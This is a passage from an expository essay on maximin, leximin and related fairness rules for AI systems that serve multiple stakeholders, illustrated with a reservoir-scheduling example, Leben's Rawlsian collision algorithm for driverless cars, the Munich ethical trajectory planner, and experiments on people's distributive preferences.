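Adding a stakeholder $j$ adds one utility to the list over which each action's minimum is taken, so every action's score stays the same or falls. The highest score therefore cannot rise, which gives $v(N \cup \{j\}) \le v(N)$. The highest score also cannot fall below 0, because inaction is always available. In the example, it falls from 6 to 3, then to 1, then to 0.

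The proof assumes that the available actions and everyone's baseline stay the same when a person joins. It covers only the lowest gain, so a particular person may still benefit from a newcomer. With only persons 2 and 3 included, B and C both have a lowest gain of 1, and leximin picks C because its higher gain is 5 instead of 4. If person 1 joins, the choice moves to B, and person 2's gain rises from 1 to 4. *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* imposes a stricter monotonicity on fair division, under which the people already present must share the burden of making room for others. Maximin and leximin cannot guarantee this when they choose from a short list of fixed actions.

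Adding a stakeholder whose gains match those of someone already on the list changes nothing under maximin, because the minimum of 3, 3 and 4 is the same as the minimum of 3 and 4. Under the sum rule, a second farmer with person 1's gains would raise the totals to 10 for A, 9 for B and 3 for C, switching the choice from B to A. Maximin is therefore hard to manipulate by adding copies of one person, but it also gives a thousand people with identical interests no more influence than one.

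How far the AI's options narrow depends on how much people's interests differ, and two people can be enough to rule out every action. If person 2 loses as much as person 1 gains from every action, then $g_2(x) = -g_1(x)$, and the lower of the two is never above 0. The same is true if person 2's losses are any positive multiple of person 1's gains.

### How quickly the options run out

Suppose each action is equally likely to help or harm each person, independently of its effect on everyone else. An action then has a $1/2^n$ chance of helping all *n* people. With 10 people this is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one option in 1,000 helps everyone. With 20 people, the AI would need about a million options to expect one that helps everyone.

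Real interests are correlated. A drought or a burst dam hurts most farmers, so a schedule that prevents either is likely to help many of them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimated individual preferences from people's choices in four settings and calculated the average gap between the majority and minority shares on a question. If preferences were independent coin flips, this gap would be close to 0 in a large group.

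| Setting | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 0.66 |
| Which language-model answer is better | 0.60 |
| Which charity recipient should get donated food | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 0.41 |

A gap of 0.60 means the majority averages 80%. Agreement on this scale slows the loss of options but does not stop it. If each of 1,000 options had an independent 80% chance of helping each person, about 107 would survive a list of 10 people, and about one would survive a list of 31. The loss stops only if the same people tend to object together, because they then act like duplicates. People's interests can also conflict more than they would if coin flips decided who benefits, as when water for one field has to come from another.

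Wojtowicz and colleagues also studied the effect of protecting everyone, using the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Their baseline was a random choice between the two answers on offer. Some people fell below it when the model maximised total utility, and some did under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's comparisons of its answers. The researchers then maximised total utility while keeping each person's utility at or above a floor. Raising the floor towards the baseline removed the worst losses but lowered average utility. A few people at the floor caused most of this drop, and removing one of them from the calculation made everyone else better off.

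These people are in person 4's position. The result shows that very few people may determine how much must be given up to guarantee everyone a minimum, even when most people agree. Their claims may still be reasonable, since a person can be the worst off simply because they want something unusual.

### When no lottery can help everyone

So far the AI has had to pick a single schedule. If it may use a lottery, it can balance person 4's loss under A against a gain under C. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes the problem as a game based on Rawls's veil of ignorance. One player designs a world, and an opponent then decides which inhabitant the designer becomes. The opponent always picks the worst-off, so the designer does best by following maximin.

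Now let the designer choose a lottery *p* over actions and let the opponent choose weights *w* over people, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. The minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference who moves first:

$$\max_p \min_i \sum_x p(x)\, g_i(x) \;=\; \min_w \max_x \sum_i w_i\, g_i(x)$$

The left side is the largest expected gain that a lottery can guarantee to everyone. On the right, the opponent picks the weights that make the best action's weighted total as small as possible. Since inaction always scores 0, neither side can be negative. Inaction is therefore optimal exactly when both sides equal 0, which means that some weighting of the stakeholders makes no action better than nothing:

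$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every action } x$$

Such weights are enough to prove that no lottery benefits everyone. If every action has a weighted total of 0 or less, so does every lottery over those actions, whereas a lottery that gave everyone a positive expected gain would have a positive weighted total. The converse, that such weights exist whenever no lottery benefits everyone, is harder to prove and follows from the minimax theorem.

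For the four farmers, a weight of 1/3 on person 1 and 2/3 on person 4 is enough:

| Action | Weighted total |
|---|---|
| A | (1/3)(6) + (2/3)(−3) = 0 |
| B | (1/3)(3) + (2/3)(−2) = −1/3 |
| C | (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(1) = 0 |

No lottery over these schedules can give all four farmers a positive expected gain. This conclusion doesn't depend on comparing person 1's utility with person 4's. If we doubled all of person 1's numbers, weights of 1/5 and 4/5 would again give a total of 0 for A and C and a negative total for B. The AI therefore doesn't need interpersonal comparisons to determine whether it can benefit everyone, only to choose among several lotteries that do.

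Inaction may also tie with another choice as optimal. A lottery that picks A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4 gives expected gains of 0, 1.25, 3.5 and 0. Its lowest expected gain is the same as inaction's, so plain maximin ranks the two equally. But the lottery is a Pareto improvement in expectation, so leximin ranks it higher. An AI that breaks ties in favour of inaction would forgo the gains to persons 2 and 3.

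A small change in one number removes the tie. Suppose person 4 gains 2 from C instead of 1. If the AI picks A with probability *p* and C otherwise, person 1 expects $6p - 2(1-p)$ and person 4 expects $-3p + 2(1-p)$. These are equal when *p* is 4/13, which gives

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if the draw picks A (4/13) | 6 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gain if the draw picks C (9/13) | −2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
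| Expected gain | 6/13 | 17/13 | 41/13 | 6/13 |

Everyone now has an expected gain of at least 6/13. No lottery can guarantee more, because if we weight person 1's gain by 5/13 and person 4's by 8/13, the weighted total is exactly 6/13 under A and C and less under B. Each of these schedules still harms somebody when used alone, so without the lottery the AI would have kept the old schedule.

Randomisation can help with other fairness goals too. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) studies trade-offs between stakeholders' utilities and finds that random policies bring the largest gains under an egalitarian objective that it distinguishes from the Rawlsian one.

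### Before and after the draw

The lottery gives everyone an expected gain, but persons 3 and 4 lose if it picks A, and person 1 loses if it picks C. An AI that applies maximin to final outcomes prefers inaction, because the lowest gain is −3 or −2 depending on the draw, or about −2.3 on average.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued for caring about people's chances as well as their outcomes. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, such as a donated kidney, the outcome is equally good whichever of them gets it. A theory that values a lottery only by its possible outcomes therefore has no reason to prefer a coin toss to giving the kidney to one of them. Diamond judged the toss better because it gives the other person a fair chance.

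His argument supports a lottery less strongly in the reservoir case than in the kidney case. One person has to go without a kidney, and the only question is how to choose that person, whereas the reservoir AI could keep the old schedule and harm nobody. The farmer who loses can fairly ask why the AI exposed them to a loss at all, and the justification has to be the gain they could expect beforehand. That justification is stronger if they agreed to the lottery, or if the AI makes similar choices often enough for luck to even out.

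When the choice recurs, the AI may not need a lottery. If it sets a schedule each year and gains add up over time, it can use A in four years out of every thirteen and C in the other nine. The farmers' total gains over the thirteen years are then 6, 17, 41 and 6. This works only if the farmers stay for the whole cycle and can survive the bad years.

### Limiting the power of one objector

In the proof that inaction was optimal, the opponent gave persons 2 and 3 no weight at all. Cousins also considers opponents with less freedom. Suppose each person must receive at least a share γ of the equal weight they would have under the sum rule. The designer then maximises a mixture of the average and the minimum:

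$$\gamma \cdot \text{average gain} + (1-\gamma)\cdot \text{lowest gain}$$

This is the sum rule when γ is 1 and maximin when γ is 0. In the original table, B has an average gain of 1.5 and a lowest gain of −2, so it beats inaction when γ exceeds 4/7. A and C beat inaction only at higher values of γ.

Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the same threshold from a different idea, which they call public spirit. Each person accepts a personal loss if the benefit to society is large enough, and a number between 0 and 1 measures how willing they are. Person 4 would accept B if that number were at least 4/7. Another of their rules caps each person's loss at a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained.

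All these rules let the AI act by allowing it to make somebody worse off. A designer who first promised that nobody would lose should admit that the promise has changed. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) accepts that unanimity may make some collective decisions impossible, but it treats this as an objection its principle must answer and does not present a lower threshold as the same principle.

### Counting levels instead of gains

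The drift towards inaction depends on measuring everyone's utility from a baseline. Suppose the farmers have utilities of 10, 8, 3 and 9 under the present schedule. Adding the gains in the original table to these levels gives the following outcomes.

| Action | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Lowest level | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 10 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
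| A | 16 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | −3 |
| B | 13 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Maximin over levels picks C, because inaction leaves person 3 at 3 while C leaves nobody below 8. Person 1 loses 2 but had the most to begin with. Maximin over gains forbids C because person 1 would lose, however badly off person 3 already is. The sum rule picks C whether it adds levels or gains.

The proof about longer lists still applies to levels, so adding a stakeholder can never raise the highest minimum level the AI can achieve. But inaction no longer has a guaranteed score of 0 that other actions must beat. Maximin selects inaction only if it is the best available option for the people at the bottom, and in an unequal society it often won't be.

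Counting gains also protects people more when their fallback is better. Suppose person 4 starts at 6 instead of 9, while A, B and C still lead to the final levels in the table. B now gives person 4 a gain of 1, so maximin over gains picks it and person 4 finishes with 7. When person 4 started at 9, B would have meant a loss of 2, so the rule rejected it and person 4 kept 9.

This result is natural in bargaining. Bossert calls it reasonable to require that a person not lose when their fallback improves, since a better fallback strengthens their bargaining position. This requirement is harder to defend as a principle of fairness for an AI, because the fallback may reflect past theft or luck. Maximin over levels chooses C in both cases.

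Maximin over levels requires the interpersonal comparisons that the acceptable set avoids. The AI must also be willing to take from some people to help others, and people may not trust an AI with that power. A designer who wants to avoid both problems will tend to prefer gains, but will then need another way to keep a long list of stakeholders from leaving the AI unable to act.

### Paying people who lose

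One way is to compensate them. In the original table, B produces a total gain of 6 and harms only person 4. Suppose the farmers can make payments that lower the payer's utility by as much as they raise the recipient's. Person 1 pays 1.5 and person 2 pays 2.5, while person 3 receives 0.5 and person 4 receives 3.5. Everyone then gains 1.5 from B.

With payments of this kind, maximin over gains always chooses the same action as the sum rule. The lowest gain cannot exceed the average, and sharing the total equally makes the lowest gain equal to the average. The AI therefore does best by maximizing the total and dividing it equally. It does nothing only if no action has a positive total.

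Payments can also reverse the effect of adding a stakeholder. If a fifth farmer would gain 10 from B, the total rises to 16 and each person's share rises from 1.5 to 3.2. The earlier proof doesn't apply here because the newcomer's payments add to the available actions. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, similarly concludes that adding parties to a negotiation can create room for agreement as well as destroy it. In one of his examples, the owner of a risky business wants more than a cautious buyer will pay. If the buyer brings in enough partners to share the risk, together they can afford the owner's price.

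Compensation has practical limits. The AI must be able to collect the payments, and money can't make up for some losses, such as a death or the loss of a basic liberty. Even when money is enough, the AI has to find out how much each person would gain or lose, and people have a reason to mislead it.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. If these values are independent, under very mild conditions the chance of reaching an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows a yes is efficient.

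Suppose a new schedule is worth either 2 or −1 to each of a thousand farmers, with equal probability. The total is almost certainly large and positive. But one farmer's report will hardly ever decide the outcome, so a farmer who would gain 2 does better to claim a loss of 1 and ask for compensation. If every farmer reasons this way, all thousand ask to be paid and the AI has nobody to collect the money from.

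An AI might partly escape this result by inferring people's gains from their behaviour instead of asking them, although people who know this may change how they behave. Economists have also shown that when people's values are related, a designer can in theory use some people's reports to check others'. Both methods depend on good information about individuals, and the AI's estimates will often be least accurate for people with unusual interests, who are also the most likely to need compensation.

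Another response is to choose a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants, is such a rule. In their four settings, it achieved 16% to 42% less total utility than the sum rule, and the loss was smallest where people agreed most. It also doesn't protect everyone. Of the four farmers, person 1 would pick A, person 2 would pick B, and persons 3 and 4 would pick C. If each is equally likely to choose the schedule, person 4 expects to lose 0.75, using the gains in the original table.

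### Finding more options

The AI can also look for better actions. A new schedule D that gave every farmer a gain of 1 would end the deadlock. Adding an option can never lower the highest minimum gain the AI can achieve, because the AI can ignore the new option. Lotteries, rotation and payments work by adding options. A language model can add many more by giving different people different answers, whereas a reservoir can follow only one schedule at a time.

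However, searching for an acceptable option gets harder as the list of people grows. In the coin-flip model, each new person doubles the number of options the AI needs to examine, and 40 people would require about a trillion. The AI must also estimate how every option affects every person. The more schedules it examines, the more likely it is to find one that seems to benefit everyone only because some of its estimates are wrong.

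Negotiators often widen their options by combining issues, so that a party who loses on one can win on another. The AI might combine the water schedule with road repairs and send the repair crew to person 4's farm first. Sebenius finds that adding issues can create joint gains but can also reduce or destroy the room for agreement. If the farmers must settle both issues together, a dispute about the roads can block a water schedule they would all have accepted.

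When two people's interests are exactly opposed, searching for new actions can't help both of them, because any action that benefits one harms the other. Lotteries and bundles of decisions don't help either, since one person's gain is still the other's loss. Such opposition is rare among farmers, who all want a good harvest, but it can arise when one person wants another to do badly.

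## A collision rule for driverless cars

The reservoir AI could always keep the old schedule, which would leave every farmer as well off as before. A car heading towards a group of pedestrians has no such option, because staying on course will also hurt people. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a maximin rule for such situations in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The rule is an early version of maximin over individual stakeholders, and it is detailed enough for a programmer to implement.

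### Leben's procedure

The car lists everyone a collision could hurt, inside and outside the vehicle. It estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre it can still carry out, then applies maximin to these chances. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where nobody knows whether they will be the passenger or a pedestrian.

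A summary of the paper, *How to Build a Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road from behind a parked car. If the driverless car brakes and stays on course, it will hit them. If it swerves, it will hit a wall and probably kill its only passenger.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Each pedestrian | Lowest chance | Expected survivors |
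|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay on course | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
| Swerve into the wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.97 |

Maximin keeps the car on course, because the pedestrians' 5% chance of survival if it stays is better than the passenger's 1% chance if it swerves. Maximin does not use the last column, although swerving would save nearly three more people on average. If we swap the two low numbers, giving the pedestrians a 1% chance and the passenger 5%, the car swerves.

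Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, describes how a car might produce such numbers. Software would use records of past crashes to estimate each person's risk of death, based on the speed and angle of the impact and how well protected they are. It could also consider age and body size. A collision with a car carrying three people would require four estimates, one for each of them and one for the driverless car's passenger. The calculation excludes race, religion and occupation because people behind the veil would not know their own.

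The book also corrects the 2017 rule for ties, which deleted every copy of the tied lowest value before comparing what was left. Suppose that three people's utilities are 1, 2 and 2 under one action and 1, 1 and 2 under another. Deleting every 1 leaves two 2s under the first action and one 2 under the second, so the old rule would choose between them at random, even though the first action is a Pareto improvement on the second. Leben had missed this because he was thinking mainly about cases with two people. He now recommends leximin, which deletes one 1 from each side and then chooses the first action.

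Either version can shift risk onto people who have protected themselves. If the car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Critics worry that this is unfair and would discourage people from wearing helmets. Leben has a good answer to the worry about incentives: helmets help in ordinary crashes, which are far more common than these dilemmas.

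His answer on fairness is weaker. He says that the car does not target anyone, and that leximin's result is fair by definition if people behind the veil would choose leximin. But a motorcyclist can accept that nobody targeted them and still object to facing a greater risk because they wore a helmet. The appeal to the veil also depends on whether people behind it would choose leximin.

### Keeling's objections

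The philosopher Geoff Keeling objects in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that the rule lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh a large gain for someone else. Suppose that if a car keeps to its lane, its passenger has a 10% chance of survival and a cyclist has a 95% chance. If it swerves, the passenger's chance rises to 11% and the cyclist's falls to 12%. Maximin requires the car to swerve, even though the passenger gains only one percentage point and the cyclist loses 83.

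Leben replies to such cases that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if we follow it consistently. That may be true, but it gives us no reason to prefer this rule to one with milder results. A better reply is that no car can estimate survival to the nearest percentage point, so it should treat close estimates as equal. If it sorted chances into bands of 0–9%, 10–19% and so on, the passenger's 10% and 11% would tie, and leximin would keep the car in its lane for the cyclist's sake. The same bands would make the car swerve to save the four pedestrians. But the problem returns at the edge of each band. If the passenger's chances were 9% and 10%, they would fall in different bands, and the car would again sacrifice the cyclist.

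Keeling also objects that Leben's 2017 rule gives no weight to the number of people at risk. Suppose the car must hit either one person or five, and anyone it hits is certain to die. The rule deletes all the deaths on both sides, which leaves only people who are safe, so the car chooses by coin toss. Leximin deletes one death from each side, which leaves four deaths on one side and none on the other, so the car saves the five. Leben thinks leximin fits the veil of ignorance, because someone who could turn out to be anybody has a reason to care how many people do badly.

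Leximin therefore answers the objection when the lowest chances are exactly equal. But it still protects a passenger with a 1% chance of survival over pedestrians with a 5% chance, however many pedestrians there are. Precise estimates will rarely tie, so without something like bands that treat similar chances as equal, the number of people at risk will rarely affect the decision.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a driverless car between two other vehicles. Driving closer to a vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Maximin would put the car in the middle of the lane, however many people were in each vehicle, because the highest risk to any individual was lowest there. On average, participants moved the car closer to the vehicle with fewer passengers. Leben would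 not treat this as a refutation, since he thinks designers should solve the problem of cooperation between self-interested people instead of copying human moral psychology.

Keeling's most serious objection is to the assumption, which Leben's 2017 paper takes from Rawls, that people behind the veil would choose maximin. Keeling points out that survival is a primary good but a probability of survival may not be, so the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles. In the pedestrian case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people has a 24% chance of surviving if the car stays on course and a 79% chance if it swerves. A self-interested person who wants to live should therefore choose for the car to swerve.

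Rawls's conditions for using maximin do not help Leben here. The guaranteed minimum is a 5% chance of survival, which nobody would find satisfactory, and the worst outcome is death whichever way the car goes. Leben could reply that the veil is a way to justify a decision to each person, and that averaging their chances ignores the passenger's complaint. But each pedestrian has almost the same complaint, with a 5% chance of survival instead of 1%.

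Keeling also appeals to a principle about rational choice. If *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then a gamble between *A* and *C* should be better than *B*, provided the chance of *C* is small enough. Someone who prefers a pleasant trip (*A*) to a dull day at home (*B*), despite a tiny risk of a fatal crash (*C*), accepts such a gamble. Maximin rejects it however small the risk, as in Harsanyi's example of the flight to Chicago.

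A defender of maximin can reject the principle. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that a closely related axiom, continuity, is central to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. But the principle is hard to reject for road traffic, where people constantly accept small risks to get somewhere. Leben notes that most of us willingly accept the risk of flying, which killed 210 of about three billion passengers in one year. He lets people's stated preferences override his default ranking of goods, but there is no time to ask for them when a car is about to crash. His best defence is to restrict maximin to emergencies and leave ordinary driving to other rules.

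### Maximin as one cost among several

Leben defines an emergency for a driverless car as a situation in which every possible path brings the car dangerously close to another object. He reports that carmakers had said little about such cases by 2016. That year Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, said that if a car can save only one person with certainty, it should "save the one in the car". This rule puts passengers first, regardless of who would be worst off. Von Hugo added that 99% of the company's engineering work went into preventing such situations, and an engineer on Google's driverless cars said the team had never encountered one.

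But ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave on each side. Giving the cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer but puts the car's own passengers at greater risk from the truck.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner from the Technical University of Munich that makes such decisions continually. At each time step, the planner generates many possible trajectories and predicts where other road users will go. For every trajectory, it calculates each road user's risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, scored from 0 to 1. The harm estimates come from American crash records and treat people inside vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists, but they leave out age and gender.

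The planner then ranks the trajectories by category. The best are valid, followed by those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, those that lead to a collision, and those the car physically cannot follow. It takes the best category that contains any trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the risk part of the cost for a trajectory *u* and *n* road users as

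$$J_{\text{Risk}}(u) = w_M J_M(u) + w_E J_E(u) + w_B \left[ J_B(u) - \frac{J_R(u)}{n} \right]$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $J_B$ | The average risk to a road user |
| $J_E$ | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| $J_M$ | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| $J_R$ | Each person's risk times their share of responsibility for it, added up |

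The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ determine how much each principle counts. The minus sign reduces the importance of risks to people who are responsible for them, such as a cyclist who breaks a traffic rule. Nobody's share of responsibility can reach 1, so the planner never gains by endangering such a person. When valid trajectories exist, it also adds costs for discomfort and delay:

$$J_{\text{total}}(u) = J_{\text{Risk}}(u) + J_{\text{Comfort}}(u) + J_{\text{Mobility}}(u)$$

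When none exists, it considers risk alone.

Leben's rule compares chances of survival, which depend on both how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. But the maximin term $J_M$ depends only on severity, so a fatal crash counts equally whether it is likely or very unlikely.

The Munich researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were hand-designed dangerous situations. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only its own vehicle's risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. In the 2022 study, which gave all the principles equal weight, the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower than with the selfish planner, but the harm they suffered in simulated crashes was about the same.

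Geisslinger's later thesis took its weights from an online survey and also tested each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from simulated crashes.

| Planner | Its own vehicle | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Overall total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk alone | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
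| Equality alone | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin alone | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Weighted mixture | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and increased harm to the car's own occupants by about 6%. Maximin should not get the credit for this improvement, because minimising average risk alone did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists, while maximin alone did worse for them than the selfish planner.

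The likely reason is that $J_M$ ignores probability. A planner that minimises only the severity of the worst possible crash may choose a trajectory on which a crash is much more likely. The result is therefore evidence against this version of maximin, but it does not show how Leben's version would perform.

The researchers left the responsibility term out of the 2022 evaluation because the other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. In February 2023 the university announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

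### Why a weighted term keeps the car moving

Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a car that applied maximin strictly to every decision would often stay parked. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that a driverless car has to accept some remaining risk.

Suppose a car is waiting behind a delivery van on a street with pedestrians. Waiting is also dangerous, because another vehicle might hit the car from behind. To keep the example simple, the cost includes only the worst possible harm, multiplied by its weight $w_M$, and a penalty for delay.

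| Option | Worst harm | Cost of delay | Total if $w_M = 1$ | Total if $w_M = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Pass slowly | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Pass at full speed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Strict maximin makes the car wait, however long the delay. With a weight of 1, the car passes slowly, but with a weight above 2 it waits again, so a weighted term prevents freezing only if the weight is low enough. Someone has to decide how much extra danger a shorter journey is worth, and the Munich team thinks all road users should settle this by agreement.

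Leben's book reaches a similar compromise, in which maximin becomes one weighted consideration in ordinary driving. In one design, the destination attracts the car and each obstacle repels it with a force that depends on how badly a collision would harm the worst-off person. Leben accepts that a strong enough attraction could overcome the repulsion.

The maximum acceptable risk works somewhat like the acceptable set from the reservoir example, but it allows a small danger. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car without this limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter. If no trajectory meets the limit, the planner chooses from the next category instead.

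A stricter limit does not always make traffic safer. In Geisslinger's tests, total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of $10^{-5}$, but rose to 12.73 at $10^{-6}$. Geisslinger suggests that driving slowly or stopping may have caused some accidents. The simulation provides little evidence for this, because average speed was slightly higher at $10^{-6}$ than at $10^{-3}$.

### A short list and no neutral option

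The stakeholders here are the people physically at risk, and the car has to identify them within a second or so. If its sensors miss a child behind a parked van, the child's survival does not affect the decision. Miscounting the passengers in another car matters less, because under maximin the number of people with the same utility makes no difference.

*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses a wider list of stakeholders that includes policymakers and society as well as road users. Policymakers and society have an interest in how cars drive, and they can help set weights and risk limits in advance. But Leben's rule can't be applied to them, because it compares chances of surviving a collision, which these groups don't have.

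Chances of survival are also easier to compare between people, because they all fall on the same scale from 0 to 1. Even so, Leben recognises that a 50% chance may not be worth the same to a 90-year-old as to a 5-year-old. He considers multiplying each person's chance by their remaining years of healthy life, but hesitates because this comes close to ranking people by their social value.

A car also has no neutral option. Geisslinger and co-authors contrasted it in 2021 with the runaway trolley of the thought experiment, which stays on its track unless someone pulls a lever. A car's software calculates every trajectory, including the one straight ahead. Krügel and Uhl add that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the problem, because braking also distributes risk.

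Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car while a motorcyclist is following close behind. The table gives each person's chance of survival.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Motorcyclist | Passenger | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Brake hard | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Swerve into a barrier | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Leben's rule makes the car brake. A designer could instead measure gains and losses from a baseline, the manoeuvre treated as inaction, and forbid the car to make anyone worse off. If the baseline is to keep going, braking harms the motorcyclist and swerving harms the passenger, so the car has to drive into the pedestrian. If the baseline is to brake or to swerve, the car likewise has to follow the baseline.

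## Experiments on whether people want the worst-off put first

Leben did not want cars to copy human moral psychology. Other researchers think an AI serving several people should at least start from what people consider a good decision, and they have run experiments to test whether people judge decisions by maximin.

### Choosing a drink for two guests

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people to imagine that they managed a hotel and had to serve the same drink to two guests. A table of numbers showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. The paper's own example looks like this:

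| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Sum | Which rule picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 | Inequality aversion |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 | Sum rule |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 | Maximax |

Maximax picks the drink with the highest single utility. Inequality aversion favours the drink with the most even split. The researchers measured evenness by multiplying the two guests' shares of the total utility. For the first drink this gives (3/7)(4/7), or about 0.245, compared with 0.25 for a perfectly even split.

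Each participant made 20 choices, because a single choice is weak evidence of which rule a person follows. The rules often lead to the same drink. For example, a drink that suits the less happy guest also tends to give a more even split. In some tables every drink had the same sum of utilities, in others every drink had the same lowest utility, and in others each rule led to a different drink, as above.

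The researchers scored each drink under each rule *q* and divided by the best score in that table, which gives $F_q(o)$ for drink *o*. They then assumed that people usually, but not always, choose the drink with the highest weighted score:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{\sum_q \theta_q F_q(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\sum_q \theta_q F_q(o')}}$$

The weights $\theta_q$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For each participant, the researchers found the weights that made that person's 20 choices most probable and took the rule with the largest weight as the best description of the person.

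| Version of the task | People | Maximin | Sum rule | Maximax | Inequality aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant is the manager | 36 | 83% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| Robot manager, guests are friends | 35 | 83% | 9% | 9% | 0% |
| Robot manager, guests are strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| Participant is a guest but doesn't know which | 33 | 48% | 18% | 27% | 6% |

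Maximin was clearly ahead in the first four versions. In a second analysis, people's choices in the basic version scored above random ones by 19.7 standard errors on the lowest utility, 11.2 on the sum and 10.9 on equality. In the last version, which imitates the veil of ignorance, the margin was slightly larger on the sum (8.7 standard errors) than on the lowest utility (7.8). A test across all five versions found no significant difference between them, and each had about 35 people, so the shift toward the sum in the last version is only suggestive.

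The 83% figure means that maximin fitted that share of people better than three alternatives did, not that they always protect the less happy guest. Prioritarianism was not among the alternatives. A prioritarian could score each drink by adding up −1/*w* for each guest, where *w* is the guest's enjoyment. The second drink scores −0.325 and the third −0.341, so this person would make the same choice as maximin. But they would also prefer a drink worth 4 and 80 to one worth 5 and 5, which maximin forbids. No drink in the study had a sum above 16, so the experiment could not separate the two views. Gates and colleagues suggest making the trade-offs gradually more extreme to see when people switch.

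When a study allows for intermediate views, most people seem to hold one. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimated how strongly 246 parents disliked inequality when they divided resources between two children. 12.6% behaved as if they followed maximin and 10.6% as if they followed the sum rule. The other 77% fell in between.

People's choices also depend on what the utilities represent. In a 1984 experiment discussed by Gates and colleagues, Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked respondents how to divide fruit between two people. When the recipients needed the fruit for a vitamin, 82% of respondents chose the maximin division. When the recipients merely liked the fruit, 28% chose it and 35% chose the division with the largest total. An AI that treats utility from health and utility from taste as interchangeable would miss this distinction.

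In another experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row from the same table. Serving the second drink twice leaves the less happy guest with a total of 10, while serving the third and fourth once each leaves that guest with 13, because a different guest does badly each time. Maximin applied to the totals best described 87% of the 24 people who served two drinks and 71% of the 21 who served three. Maximin applied to each choice separately described their behavior less well. The groups were small, but most participants avoided the stipend committee's mistake of considering one round at a time.

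### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

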